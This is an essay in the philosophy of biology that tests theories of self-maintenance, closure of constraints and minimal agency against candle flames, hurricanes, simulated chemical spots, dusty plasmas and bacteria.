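A flame maintains itself only in suitable surroundings, and it has no other way to continue when the oxygen or wax runs out. Bickhard calls a system recursively self-maintenant if it helps maintain its ability to maintain itself, which it does by switching between ways of keeping going as conditions change. He imagines a science-fiction flame that looks for a new candle when the old one runs low. His real example is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient but tumbles if it is swimming down one.

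The biology supports the example. A researcher named Berg built a microscope that kept a single swimming bacterium in view by moving the stage beneath it, so the stage's movements traced the bacterium's path. Quanta Magazine's *What Physical Life Force Turns Biology's Wheels* (2026) describes the path as alternating between straight runs and chaotic tumbles. The cell swims straight by default. It keeps going while the concentration of nutrients rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, so the bacterium drifts towards food without steering.

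A flame also responds to its surroundings. It bends in a draught and recovers, and it shrinks when less wax reaches it. But these are direct effects of a change in the air or the fuel. A bacterium tumbles because its receptors have detected a falling concentration of nutrients, which can happen while it still has plenty of energy. It can therefore turn away from a shortage before the shortage harms it.

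Because the signal is separate from the food, it can also mislead the bacterium. Bickhard says, for example, that a bacterium will swim towards saccharin, a sweetener, just as it swims towards sugar. *E. coli* also moves towards some natural compounds that it does not take up, and certain amino acids of little nutritional value attract it more strongly than any sugar does. Biologists still find this puzzling.

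Bickhard treats the saccharin case as a primitive kind of error. By continuing to swim, the bacterium in effect indicates that its surroundings are right for doing so, which is false. From this he derives a basic form of representation, meaning a state that is about the world and can be true or false of it. This is a much bolder claim than the contrast with the flame. One can accept that a bacterium changes how it maintains itself, and a flame does not, without thinking that the bacterium represents anything.

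The scale continues above the bacterium, which in Bickhard's view has no choice about whether to swim or tumble. A frog that sees a fly and the shadow of a hawk at the same moment can either flick out its tongue or jump into the water. If it tries for the fly and misses, it can also discover the error and perhaps learn from it. Bickhard's *Function, Anticipation, Representation* extends the scale through learning and emotions to reflexive consciousness.

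### Does the pattern make one of its own constraints?

Bickhard claims that a flame contributes to its own maintenance, and that contribution may be no more than a supply of heat. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo's 2001 doctoral thesis makes a claim about constraints. According to Mossio and Bich, it holds that every self-organised physical pattern is maintained by a set of constraints, at least one of which the pattern itself produces. In a liquid heated on a plate, the plate would be an external constraint and the circulation would be one that the pattern produces.

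In a 1988 book that developed ideas of the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers argued that dissipative structures can react to a certain range of disturbances in ways that preserve them, and can manage their exchanges with the environment. A hurricane arguably does both, since it tends to return to its maximum wind speed and its winds increase its supply of heat. "Manage" is a generous word for this, though, because nothing in the storm detects that it is too strong or too weak.

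*Bio-analog dissipative structures and principles of biological behavior* (*BioSystems*, 2024) broadens the comparison further by attributing end-directedness, self-maintenance and adaptability to non-living dissipative structures. It proposes that biologists think of organisms as sophisticated dissipative structures instead of machines. How much of this is justified depends on what particular structures do, and some of the most detailed cases come from simulated chemistry.

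### Chemical spots that move and divide

Froese, Virgo and Ikegami (2013), in *Motility at the origin of life*, worked with the Gray–Scott model, a simulation of two substances that react and spread across a surface. Substance A serves as food. Substance B is an autocatalyst, which means that it promotes its own production: when two molecules of B meet one of A, the result is three molecules of B. Meanwhile, B decays into a waste product. If a and b are the concentrations at a given point, they change over time as follows:

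∂a/∂t = DA∇²a − ab² + r(1 − a)

∂b/∂t = DB∇²b + ab² − kb

The first term on the right of each equation describes how A and B spread, at rates DA and DB. The term ab² describes the reaction, which uses up A and makes B. The surrounding solution supplies A at a rate set by r, and B decays at a rate set by k.

For some values of r and k, B forms separate spots. At the centre of a spot, the reaction makes more B than decays, and the surplus spreads outwards. Further out, the concentration of B is too low for the reaction to replace what decays, so B dies away. The spot has no membrane and holds its shape only while these processes balance.

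An existing spot can survive in some conditions where a new one would not form. Froese and colleagues regard this as a sign that the spot actively reproduces the conditions it needs. They also used a "virtual pipette" to add or remove chemicals near a spot. When they added food, the spot moved towards it, and with enough food it divided in two. When they removed food, the spot moved away, and they could chase it around the surface. If the pipette came too close too quickly, the spot disappeared.

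The spot moves towards food by a simpler mechanism than a bacterium uses to follow a gradient. B grows faster on the side with more food and dies back on the other, which shifts the spot. The spot has no receptor separate from the reaction that sustains it. Only a substance that speeds up the reaction can attract the spot, so an inert one could not lure it as saccharin lures Bickhard's bacterium. Froese and colleagues likewise describe the spots' behaviour as a by-product of their metabolism, whereas organisms rely on specialised processes partly detached from their metabolism.

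In two variants of the model, spots moved without an external gradient. In one, the waste slowed the reaction, so a spot grew away from its own waste and left a trail that kept it moving. One spot curled into a spiral, trapped itself in an area full of waste and disappeared. The other variant added a third substance, C, which consumes B much as B consumes A. C formed a small "tail" behind a spot. The spot grew away from the tail and the tail followed, so the two travelled together.

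The tail contributes nothing to the spot's chemistry but can still be an advantage. Tailed spots spread into empty areas sooner than plain ones, though they could not invade areas plain spots already occupied. When the researchers periodically removed the food from random patches in one half of the surface, tailed spots persisted there, but plain spots crowded them out in the undisturbed half. Tails often passed to both offspring when a spot divided, and a plain spot could gain one from a passing neighbour.

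Froese and colleagues use the tail to challenge the claim that simple dissipative structures lack differentiation. The tail is a distinct structure with its own contribution, and a spot can survive losing it. They conclude that much simpler systems than Moreno's group expected can meet the requirement. But the dependence runs one way, since the tail needs the spot. In the simulations, the tail also mainly helped populations recolonise cleared ground faster, rather than helping any single spot maintain itself. Virgo came closer to mutual dependence in a simulation with different equations, where two neighbouring spots whose reactions catalysed each other joined into one system.

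Froese and colleagues present a proof of concept and do not claim to have modelled a living thing. They say that organisms differ from other dissipative structures by adaptively regulating how they maintain themselves. Spots also form in real chemicals, not only in simulations. Haim and Li's *Breathing Spots in a Reaction-Diffusion System* describes spots that appeared in a gel disc 0.3 millimetres thick, in contact with a constantly replenished solution. The experiment did not reproduce the tails or the competition.

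### Dust in a plasma

A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, so it contains free charges. Some plasmas also contain dust grains, which pick up charge and can arrange themselves into crystals and strings. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such plasmas have the physical prerequisites of autonomy, though not life.

Hinrichs and colleagues' main example is a helical string of grains. The grains repel one another, but ions streaming onto them redistribute the nearby charge so that the grains attract at some distances. The string channels the ions, which produce the attraction that holds it together. When the stream stops, the string falls apart at once. They call this a literal case of Moreno and Mossio's closure of constraints.

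As they describe it, the loop contains one self-made constraint, the string, and one process, the flow of ions. That fits Kauffman's work-constraint cycle, but closure would need a second constraint that the string depends on, and they do not identify one. They also acknowledge that laboratory plasmas rely on an external voltage and gas flow. They suggest that some plasmas in space might confine themselves, but nobody has established this.

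The paper's evidence about plasmas comes from earlier research, and its new results from computer simulations of other systems. To test their measure of closure, Hinrichs and colleagues compared a simulated convection pattern, which they treated as lacking closure, with a Gray–Scott pattern, which they treated as having it. They summarised each pattern by a single number, the standard deviation of its values across space. They used this number to estimate how well each system's past predicted its future, how much the energy supply reduced the loss of information, and how strongly the pattern responded to noise.

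The results did not match the predictions that Hinrichs and colleagues had registered in advance. On the information measure, convection scored +0.69 and the Gray–Scott pattern −0.69, the opposite of what they had predicted. The noise measure also contradicted their prediction, and the closure measure hardly separated the two patterns, at 0.948 and 0.988. They concluded that their single number reflected how active a pattern was, and they do not claim to have measured closure. In a follow-up, they counted the separate patches in each pattern, which did distinguish the two, with about 64 for convection and 192 for Gray–Scott. However, a pattern can break into many patches without maintaining itself, and they accept that the count only correlates with closure. Their abstract nevertheless states that plasmas satisfy every condition for minimal physical autonomy, although they support the closure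 condition only by argument.

They also say that plasmas are recursively self-maintaining, because the dust rearranges itself as the energy supply varies. But water also changes its structure when it freezes, and it doesn't do so in order to remain water. Bickhard's definition requires the change to help the system keep going, and nobody has shown that the rearrangements do this for the dust.

Hinrichs and colleagues' argument about pausing is more persuasive. A simulation of a plasma can stop for a year and resume from the same state, but a real plasma would dissolve. They see this constant risk of dissolution as the physical root of norms, and argue that AI systems on ordinary hardware lack it. A candle flame faces this risk as much as any plasma does.

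### Whether external conditions do all the work

Other writers deny that dissipative structures do anything to maintain themselves. Mossio and Bich count Anderson and Stein, James Crutchfield, and Gianfranco Minati and Eliano Pessa among these sceptics. In *Broken Symmetry, Emergent Properties, Dissipative Structures, Life*, Anderson and Stein (1981) asked whether the four things in their title are related. According to an editor's abstract quoted on the web page *Dissipative Structures*, they compared how order arises at equilibrium, as in a phase change, with how it arises far from equilibrium.

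The sceptics hold that external conditions and a suitable starting state are enough to produce the pattern, and that the attractor causes nothing. As Mossio and Bich summarise this view, describing the pattern as determining itself would be a projection by the observer. They cite an earlier paper by Bich for this last point, but add that they have also defended the opposite view elsewhere.

*Living systems*, a paper on autonomy and autopoiesis, begins by observing that nobody describes a candle flame as consuming wax because it seeks to preserve itself. This everyday usage seems to support the sceptics, but Bickhard can agree with the observation, since he claims that the flame's effects help to keep it burning, not that the flame seeks anything.

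He also argues generally against the claim that patterns cause nothing. He says the claim assumes that the world consists of particles and that only the particles, not their arrangement, have causal power. Modern physics instead describes fields, which are always in process and organised, so organisation must have a causal role. If this argument works, it applies to the organisation of a stone as well as a flame. It therefore removes one objection to self-maintenance without showing which things maintain themselves.

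A better test is to light one of two identical candles in the same room. An hour later, the match is gone, but the lit candle is still burning and the other is not. Both have the same wax, wick and air, so external conditions alone do not determine whether there is a flame.

The sceptics can fairly reply that they included the starting state, and that the match changed it. Having two possible states does not prove self-maintenance. A marble in a bowl with two hollows stays in whichever hollow it first rolls into, without maintaining itself there. The reaction in Haim and Li's gel also has two stable states when evenly mixed, one acidic and one near neutral, and the same supply of chemicals allows either.

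If someone blows out a candle halfway through the hour, its starting state and supplies can't explain why it stopped burning, because the starting state was the same as before and the supplies are intact. The flame had kept burning because its own heat kept vaporizing wax into fuel, and the breath interrupted that process. A marble resting in a hollow doesn't depend on any comparable process to stay there. Anyone can run this test, whatever they think flames are trying to do, so the flame's dependence on its own heat isn't just an observer's interpretation.

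Convection cells in a heated liquid are different, because the hot plate, not the circulation, maintains the temperature difference that drives them. Sceptics therefore have a stronger case against self-maintenance in convection cells than in flames or hurricanes, and a single verdict on all dissipative structures is likely to be wrong for some of them.

The match test supports Bickhard's claim that a flame helps to keep itself alight. The evidence for Ruiz-Mirazo's claim, that the flame does this by constraining itself, is much weaker. The flame's heat passes energy to the wax, so the heat is an input and not a constraint on Montévil and Mossio's definition. A better candidate is the shape of the draught, which directs fresh air to the base of the flame and stays much the same as air passes through. But the draught is not essential, since a candle in orbit burns without one.

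### Where agency begins on the scale

A graded view still needs a criterion for which systems are agents. If helping to keep oneself going were enough, candle flames and hurricanes would be agents, which few people believe. Requiring recursive self-maintenance, the next level in Bickhard's account, would include bacteria and exclude flames. If agency requires a choice between actions, his account implies that it starts somewhere between bacteria and frogs. Froese and colleagues grant that their spots may fail strict criteria for agency, because the spots' internal processes lack differentiated functions.

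Others expect a sharp boundary. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that being far from equilibrium does not direct a system towards any end, and that end-directedness arises through a radical transition. A graded view can allow for such a transition, just as water warms gradually and then boils, but its proponents would have to explain what changes at the transition.

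Recursive self-maintenance is the most natural candidate, but Bickhard's definition doesn't specify where the ability to switch has to come from. In many gas boilers, a sensor detects that the flame has gone out and triggers a spark to relight it. If the flame and its controls count as one system, that system changes what it does when the burning is under threat, and the change keeps the burning going. But engineers built the sensor and the igniter, and the flame does nothing to maintain either of them. Bickhard could answer that the controls are not part of the self-maintaining system. He would then need a rule for deciding what is part of it, and the obvious one is that the system has to help make or maintain its own controls. That rule would bring the graded view close to requiring closure.

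## The objection that closure depends on how a system is described

Closure seems a natural way to state the rule that a system must help make its own controls to count as an agent. The criterion would have to include cells, exclude candle flames, and give the same answer whoever applied it. Some critics argue that the account built on closure lets in too much, and others that whether a system qualifies depends on how finely an investigator chooses to describe it.

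### Leaks, obesity and panic attacks

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that the organizational account assigns functions to things that plainly have none. He calls this the liberality objection and traces it to Larry Wright's 1973 theory that, roughly, a thing has the function of producing an effect if it is there because it produces that effect. Christopher Boorse replied to Wright in 1976 with the example of a leaking laboratory hose that gives off a noxious chemical, which knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak is still there because it knocks out scientists, yet that is not its function. Similarly, obesity can make a person less active, and inactivity helps to keep the person obese, but obesity does not have the function of making people inactive.

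Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan excluded such cases by tying functions to natural selection, since obesity did not spread by making people inactive. Organizational theorists instead keep Wright's idea and add a condition to it. Garson examines three such conditions and rejects them all.

Gerhard Schlosser adds a complexity requirement, that the system must be able to keep itself going by different routes as circumstances change. The mimic octopus, for example, can pass for a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake, whereas the hose can only leak. Garson's counterexample is panic disorder. According to the therapist David Clark, a person notices an odd sensation, such as light-headedness in a yoga posture, and mistakes it for the start of a heart attack. Fear makes the person more alert to further sensations, and this builds into a panic attack. One attack makes others more likely by at least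 two routes. The person watches for sensations more closely, and avoids the posture, so never discovers that it was harmless. Panic disorder has the variety of routes that Schlosser requires, but clinicians regard it as a dysfunction.

Mossio and colleagues also require differentiation, meaning that different parts must contribute in different ways. Garson thinks panic disorder meets this condition too. Vigilance leads people to misread sensations, false beliefs lead to avoidance, and the attacks reinforce both.

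Peter McLaughlin requires that the effect benefit the system, which a leak in a hose cannot do because a hose has no good of its own. He draws on Marc Bedau's example of clay crystals, which can copy themselves with something like inheritance although nothing is good or bad for them. Garson replies that McLaughlin never explains what it means to have a good, and suspects that any explanation would rely on values that a naturalistic theory should avoid.

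These objections concern functions, and Garson allows that the organizational theory might still succeed as an account of biological autonomy or individuality. But the later version of the theory, as described in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, defines functions so that a part has one only if the organisation it helps to maintain realises closure. The parts of panic disorder would therefore have functions only if the disorder were closed.

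Closure theorists can deny that a panic attack is closed. Mossio and Bich say that not every circular arrangement counts as closure. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* likewise says that two things that influence each other are closed only if they jointly produce and maintain the constraints they need to operate. Billiard balls on a frictionless table could keep colliding for ever, but the collisions would not produce the balls. Similarly, a panic attack does not build the nerves it depends on.

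They do help to maintain beliefs and habits that last from one attack to the next and shape how the person reacts. Those look like constraints. Montévil and Mossio could appeal to their rule that only the largest closed set counts, which here is the whole organism. The rule works for the heart, because the rest of the body needs the heart. But the body does not need the panic, which depends on the body as a parasite depends on its host. Garson also sees little point in restricting the account to whole organisms, since its supporters have extended it to ecosystems.

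He accepts that harmful things can have functions. He thinks the parts of a tumour do, because cancer cells undergo selection inside the body and can evolve resistance to treatment. His case against giving panic disorder a function relies on a judgement about what has a function, but so does the organizational theorists' refusal to give functions to the parts of flames. He also points out that almost all clinicians and scientists describe the disorder in terms of dysfunction.

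### A flame described more finely

Other critics think the problem is more basic than a few awkward examples. Closure theorists treat constraints as objective features of the world, but these critics argue that the number of constraints in a system, and the relations between them, depend on how investigators describe it. A candle flame produces at most one constraint on the usual description, but they argue that it realises closure on a more thorough one.

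Biologists shift between descriptions. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* gives the example of an amoeba's outer membrane, which constrains exchanges with the surroundings but is also a process, since the amoeba continually rebuilds it. A red blood cell is a fixed container for the reactions inside it and also part of the moving blood that an artery guides. Much of this shifting is harmless, because the definition ties each constraint to a time scale. The choice between coarse and fine descriptions is a more serious problem. A cell described as a single pattern that keeps itself going by taking in food would have one constraint, like the flame. If biologists describe cells in detail and flames in outline, the contrast between them may come from the descriptions. Montévil and Mossio had criticised the theory of autopoiesis for leaving the level of description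 open, and the objection makes the same criticism of their own account.

A fair comparison examines the flame in the same detail. For each part of a burning candle, we ask whether it affects some process and whether it stays unchanged during that process. The answers below are inferences from the physics of candles, and the critics might divide the flame into different parts.

| Part | Process it shapes, and time scale | Does it meet both conditions? | What maintains it |
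|---|---|---|---|
| Wick | The rise of melted wax, over seconds | Yes | A factory made it, but the flame can trim its length |
| Wax rim | The movement of melted wax across the pool, over seconds or minutes | Yes; it sinks only over hours | The draught, which cools the candle's edge |
| Draught | The passage of fresh air, in under a second | Yes, if the shape of a flow counts | Hot gas rising from the flame |
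| Shape of the flame | The meeting of vapour and oxygen, in under a second | Yes, if the shape is distinct from the burning | Vapour from the wick |
| Heat | The melting of wax, over seconds | No; the wax absorbs it | The burning |

Heat is the most important thing the flame supplies, but it fails the test because it is an input to the melting of the wax. Mobility Engineering's *Multiphysics Analysis of a Burning Candle* (2010) reports local flame temperatures above 1400 °C.

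The other four parts pass, with some doubt about the draught and the flame's shape. Whether they form a closed set depends on the wick. *Modeling a Burning Candle, How Would You Do It?*, a blog post from the software company COMSOL, explains that modern wicks curl as they burn. The curl pushes the tip into the hot part of the flame, where it burns off. People used to have to trim wicks by hand, because shorter wicks burn more slowly and steadily, with less smoke.

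So the flame's shape helps determine where the wick burns away, and the wick's length helps determine how much vapour feeds the flame, and therefore the flame's shape. Each acts on a process that determines a relevant aspect of the other. Closure theorists might object that the flame acts on the wick by transferring energy to it as heat. Montévil and Mossio answer the same objection about the heart by separating its energy from its architecture, and a critic can separate the flame's heat from its shape in the same way.

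The draught and the rim then join the set. The flame's shape determines where air heats up and rises, the draught leaves a rim at the candle's edge, and the rim holds the pool that feeds the wick. The rim affects the flame only through the flame's fuel supply, but the definition allows indirect dependence in that direction. Enzymes depend on a cell's membrane in a similar way, because it keeps their ingredients together.

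The critics therefore have a good case if the definitions are taken literally. But the result is absurd, because a candle with a curling wick would realise closure, while an older one that someone had to trim with scissors might not. Few people would believe that a change in how wicks were made moved candles across the line between flames and organisms.

A stricter rule about dependence would exclude the candle, but it causes problems in biology. Some enzymes become active only after a target molecule binds to them and changes their shape. The target itself is unchanged, so it counts as a constraint on the process. If the target comes from outside the cell, the last step in making the active enzyme depends on something the cell did not make. Critics infer that a strict rule would exclude the enzyme from the closed set, while a loose one would include parts of the environment that the cell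 affects through a long chain of causes. Montévil and Mossio can include the enzyme because they require direct dependence for only one relevant aspect, and ribosomes still act directly on its chain of amino acids. The same leniency admits the wick, because the flame has to determine only its length.

A better answer comes from Mossio and Bich, who ask of the water cycle whether it would still exist if it stopped affecting its constraints. A flame would. If the rim gives way, the candle drips but usually keeps burning, and a tea light has a metal cup instead of a rim. Candles burn in orbit without a draught, and an untrimmed wick smokes but stays lit. The only item on the list that a flame cannot lose is its own shape. The test has to apply to the constraints together, since an animal can live without its eyes, but a flame could lose all of its supporting constraints and no cell could.

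### Is a hurricane closed?

A hurricane is harder to exclude, because its parts are more distinct than a flame's and it needs them. Garson classes hurricanes with candle flames as self-maintaining systems but does not discuss their parts. The table applies the two conditions to the storm as Emanuel describes it, but the judgments about whether it meets them are not his.

| Part | Process it shapes, and time scale | Does it meet both conditions? | What in the storm maintains it |
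|---|---|---|---|
| Warm core | The flow of surface air towards the centre, over eight hours or more | Roughly, once the storm is steady | Heat released in the eyewall; the rotation, which keeps dry air out |
| Rotation | The mixing of dry air into the core, over about an hour | Yes | Air flowing inwards, which circles faster as it nears the centre |
| Eyewall | The rise of damp air, over about an hour | Yes, if a ring of moving cloud counts as one thing | Inflow and rotation, which settle where the air turns upwards |
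| Inflow | Evaporation from the sea, over hours | No; the air warms, takes up water and loses energy to friction | Low pressure beneath the warm core |

As a rough estimate, air moving inwards at 10 metres per second takes more than eight hours to cover 300 kilometres, and air rising at 5 metres per second takes about 50 minutes to climb 15 kilometres.

The warm core is a doubtful case. One could class it as an input, like the heat of a flame, because its warmth is stored energy that helps to drive the wind. But the arrangement of the warm air also matters, since the same warmth spread evenly over the ocean would not draw air towards any centre.

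If the warm core counts, it and the rotation maintain each other. The low pressure beneath the core renews the winds, and the winds keep dry air out of the core. The eyewall belongs to the same set, because its position depends on the rotation and the core depends on the heat released in the eyewall. The storm needs all three. If the core stopped renewing the winds, for example, friction would slow them and the storm would die. Described this way, a hurricane satisfies the definition of closure and passes the test that the water cycle and the candle fail.

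A mature storm's warm core and its rotation may not be separate constraints. Above the storm's lowest layer, the air is close to a balance between pressure, rotation and gravity, so meteorologists can work out how much warmer the core is than its surroundings from the way the wind changes with height, and vice versa. The warm core and the rotation therefore look like two aspects of one state, whereas nobody could work out a cell's ribosomes from its membrane in this way.

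The storm's constraints also barely outlast the processes they shape. In Emanuel's equation the wind takes about 15 hours to adjust, less than twice as long as air may spend flowing inwards. Many enzymes complete a reaction in a few thousandths of a second and last for minutes or days, at least ten thousand times as long. The description "unchanged while the process takes place" therefore fits an enzyme well but a warm core only loosely.

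The critics are therefore only partly right. A hurricane's low pressure and its barrier against dry air exist, and depend on each other, however anyone describes them. But the definitions leave open whether to count them as several constraints or as one, and whether the hurricane is closed depends on that choice.

### Catalysts that make one another

There is less doubt about how many constraints a molecular system has. García-Valdecasas describes a set in which molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. He uses it to criticise Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis. The set produces and renews its own members, as the theory requires, and lacks only a physical boundary. Maturana and Varela excluded such sets because an outside container fixes their limits. García-Valdecasas finds this somewhat arbitrary, since Varela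 also held that life depends on organisation and not on particular materials. Yet he sees nothing purposive in the set, because the reactions only produce more molecules and don't benefit any individual.

Although he aims the example at autopoiesis, it also tests closure of constraints. Each catalyst comes out of its reaction unchanged and depends directly on another that acts in its production, so the three form a closed set on Montévil and Mossio's definitions. This does not contradict them, because they never claimed that every closed system is an organism. But a loop of three catalysts is very simple, and if chemists can keep one running, it would count against Mossio and Bich's expectation that any real closed network would have to be nearly as complex as a living thing.

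García-Valdecasas also objects to closure of constraints on other grounds. He argues that constraints that support one another don't form an individual unless a higher-order constraint holds them together. He also finds no argument from closure theorists that the system's work is for that individual's benefit. And he doubts that they agree on which systems count as self-determining, since Mossio and Bich were willing, though reluctantly, to include flames and storms.

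He prefers Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics, which Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) return to in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. The theory's central model is the autogen, a hypothetical object like a virus without genes. Its catalysts make one another, and a by-product of their reactions assembles into a shell around them. The shell closes the catalysts in, which stops the reactions before they use up their ingredients. If the shell breaks where ingredients are plentiful, the reactions start again and a new shell forms.

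García-Valdecasas contrasts this with flames and tornadoes, which on his view tend to use up the energy differences that drive them as fast as they can. Scientists dispute how general that tendency is. Still, the contrast avoids the problem of counting parts, because it depends on whether something the system makes holds back the process that would exhaust its supply. An autogen's shell does this. A candle's wick limits how fast the wax burns, but the flame did not make the wick. A hurricane slows itself by cooling the sea, but this damages its supply instead of saving it. Teleodynamics therefore offers a difference of kind, as García-Valdecasas intends, but it does so by replacing closure, not defending it, and the autogen is still a model.

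### How closure theorists can answer

Closure theorists might appeal to the number of constraints. A bacterium makes more than a thousand kinds of enzyme, while a candle has four doubtful candidates for constraints and a hurricane has three. Going from one constraint to two would be a difference of kind, but a hurricane may already have more than one. Any higher threshold would be arbitrary, so the numbers alone support only a large difference of degree.

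Defenders of closure can answer the objection better by looking at how a system makes each constraint. A cell builds an enzyme as a separate object, which stays intact when the reaction it catalyzes stops. A flame's draught is just moving air, so it ends when the air stops moving. A hurricane's rotation and eyewall are also moving air, and its warm core soon fades once air stops rising. A candle's rim and wick remain after the flame goes out, but neither maintains the other except through the flame.

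If every member of a closed set must be a separately made thing that survives a pause in the process it shapes, then cells qualify but flames and hurricanes do not, and the difference is one of kind. This rule also largely answers the objection that closure depends on how a system is described, because an investigator can stop the process and see what is left.

The rule would add to Montévil and Mossio's definition, which requires only that a constraint stay unchanged while the process runs. Mossio, Bich and Moreno would have to stop counting the pattern of convection in a heated liquid as a constraint. Some things that shape processes in living bodies, such as differences in concentration that last only while molecules keep flowing, would no longer count either. That seems acceptable, since a cell has plenty of other constraints. The loop of three catalysts would still satisfy the rule,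 so the rule would separate cells from flames without separating life from simple chemistry.

Moreno and Mossio also contrast flames, which appear by themselves, with organisms, which do not. This is a good rule of thumb, but it leaves a difference of degree, because it concerns how likely a system is to appear without a history. It also concerns a system's origins rather than its organisation. The copy of an animal that Bickhard imagines would have no ancestors but would have the same closed set of constraints as the original.

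### Closure as a model

Another defence is that closure is a deliberately general model, which should be judged by whether it helps researchers design experiments and more specific models. On this view, closure theorists should not try to state necessary and sufficient conditions for life or function, so a counterexample such as panic disorder is only a limited problem for them.

The defence draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that a model cannot be fully general, realistic and precise at once. Closure is less precise so that it can cover every organism. A comparable model, the Carnot engine, is too idealised to build but still helps to explain real engines and hurricanes. Montévil and Mossio call their description schematic and hope that others can use it to develop models of particular organisms.

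Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto modelled mammary cells growing in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres. Their model has five interacting layers of constraints, and its cells can pull on their neighbours, divide, move at random or die. The cells constrain one another directly and by rearranging the fibres around them. Because researchers control the conditions in the dish, they can add or remove constraints and see what each contributes. Ecologists have used the same ideas to model the small ecosystem that lives in a bromeliad, a plant whose leaves collect water.

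This work gives biologists a reason to keep the concept of closure, but it does not settle whether a hurricane is closed. If usefulness is the test, a meteorologist may model the storm as a closed set whenever that helps, and there is no further question of whether it really is one. Closure theorists have wanted more than a useful model, since they present closure as part of the causal structure of living things.

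The ecological work also relies on what Montévil and Mossio call a tendency to closure, which comes in degrees, so an ecosystem can have a good deal of it without being fully closed. Applying this measure to storms and flames would put them on the same scale as organisms, much as Bickhard does.

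## What closure adds to agency, and whether agency needs it

Closure theorists care whether a hurricane is closed partly because they think closure bears on agency. Unlike a hurricane striking a coast, a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient seems to be trying to do something, and it can fail. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, the simple precursors of cells, up to human beings. He argues that in agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

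Someone can accept this contrast and still deny that closure explains it. Closure might be all that agency requires, one of several requirements, or something that living agents happen to have and other agents could lack. A program that makes nothing it depends on could be an agent only in the third case.

### Three conditions for minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), began with definitions used in AI and robotics. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counted as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The computer scientist Pattie Maes defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. Such definitions use words like "acting" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. According to Barandiaran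 and colleagues, they share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They turned this idea into three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

**Individuality.** The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell keeps rebuilding itself and the membrane around it. The argument for this condition is that if an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on. This regress shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, because once people exist, they could draw the boundary of a robot.

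**Interactional asymmetry.** The system must be a source of activity and not merely undergo what happens to it. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the obvious test, which is whether the system supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. They also doubt that statistical measures of influence will do. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. Their own test is whether the system can change the terms on which it interacts with its environment, which they write as follows:

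dS/dt = FQ(S, E)

dE/dt = GQ(S, E)

Δp = HT(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Q stands for all the conditions that shape the interaction between them, and p for those that the agent can alter. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike, since each affects the other. The third, which holds only for some interval T, breaks the symmetry because a change in the agent's state changes the conditions. The diver changes the conditions when she uses her muscles to move from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then determines nearly all of her motion.

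**Normativity** requires the system to regulate its interaction by a norm that it can meet or fail to meet and that comes from the system itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in that person's own body, but they are not actions, because no norm of the person's regulates them. A planet cannot act either, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

The table gives the five verdicts in *Defining Agency*. The last row, a candle flame, is not in the paper, and its verdict is inferred from the conditions.

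| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water or sugar by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame | Partly | Doubtful | Only if flames have norms | No |

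The bacterium clearly passes each test. Its metabolism makes its parts and membrane, and determines which chemicals are food for it and which are poison. By tumbling or swimming straight, it changes its exposure to those chemicals.

A flame is hard to grade against these conditions. Its edge lies where wax vapour meets enough oxygen to burn, and the burning helps determine where that is, so no container or observer sets the boundary. But the flame builds nothing like a membrane. On asymmetry, the flame mostly responds to changes in air and fuel, though a flame that burns off the tip of a curling wick alters a condition on its own fuel supply, which is roughly what the third equation describes. The verdict then depends on normativity. Barandiaran and colleagues apply that condition somewhat loosely in their table, where the kitten passes because the warmth keeps its temperature within livable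 bounds, although the kitten regulates nothing. By the same standard, a flame that melts wax fast enough to keep burning might pass too, if it has any norms to satisfy.

Their full definition is stricter than the checklist. It defines an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and so helps to sustain itself. A flame is not an agent on this definition because it regulates nothing adaptively, but the case still shows that the source of norms matters a great deal.

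### From "it would cease to exist" to "it ought to"

The usual answer goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that an organism's existence is never assured because, unlike a rock, it must keep doing things to persist. Enactivists, who ground the mind in the self-maintenance of living bodies, took up this idea in the 2000s and called the condition precariousness. On this view, whatever keeps a precarious system going is good for it and whatever destroys it is bad for it, whether or not anyone is observing.

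Closure theorists make the argument more exact. Each constraint in a closed system depends on others in the system, and if one stops doing its part, the system that maintains them all fails. So each constraint ought to do its part, as the heart ought to pump, and the system must behave in certain ways, because otherwise it would cease to exist. Moreno's group regards this "ought" as an objective fact about the organism, independent of anybody's interests or point of view.

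Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, accepts the facts but denies that the "ought" follows from them. In his example, there would be no rain if the sun did not warm the water, and the sun shapes this process without being altered by it, so at that level of description it looks like a constraint. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the sun ought to warm the water, or that doing so is its function.

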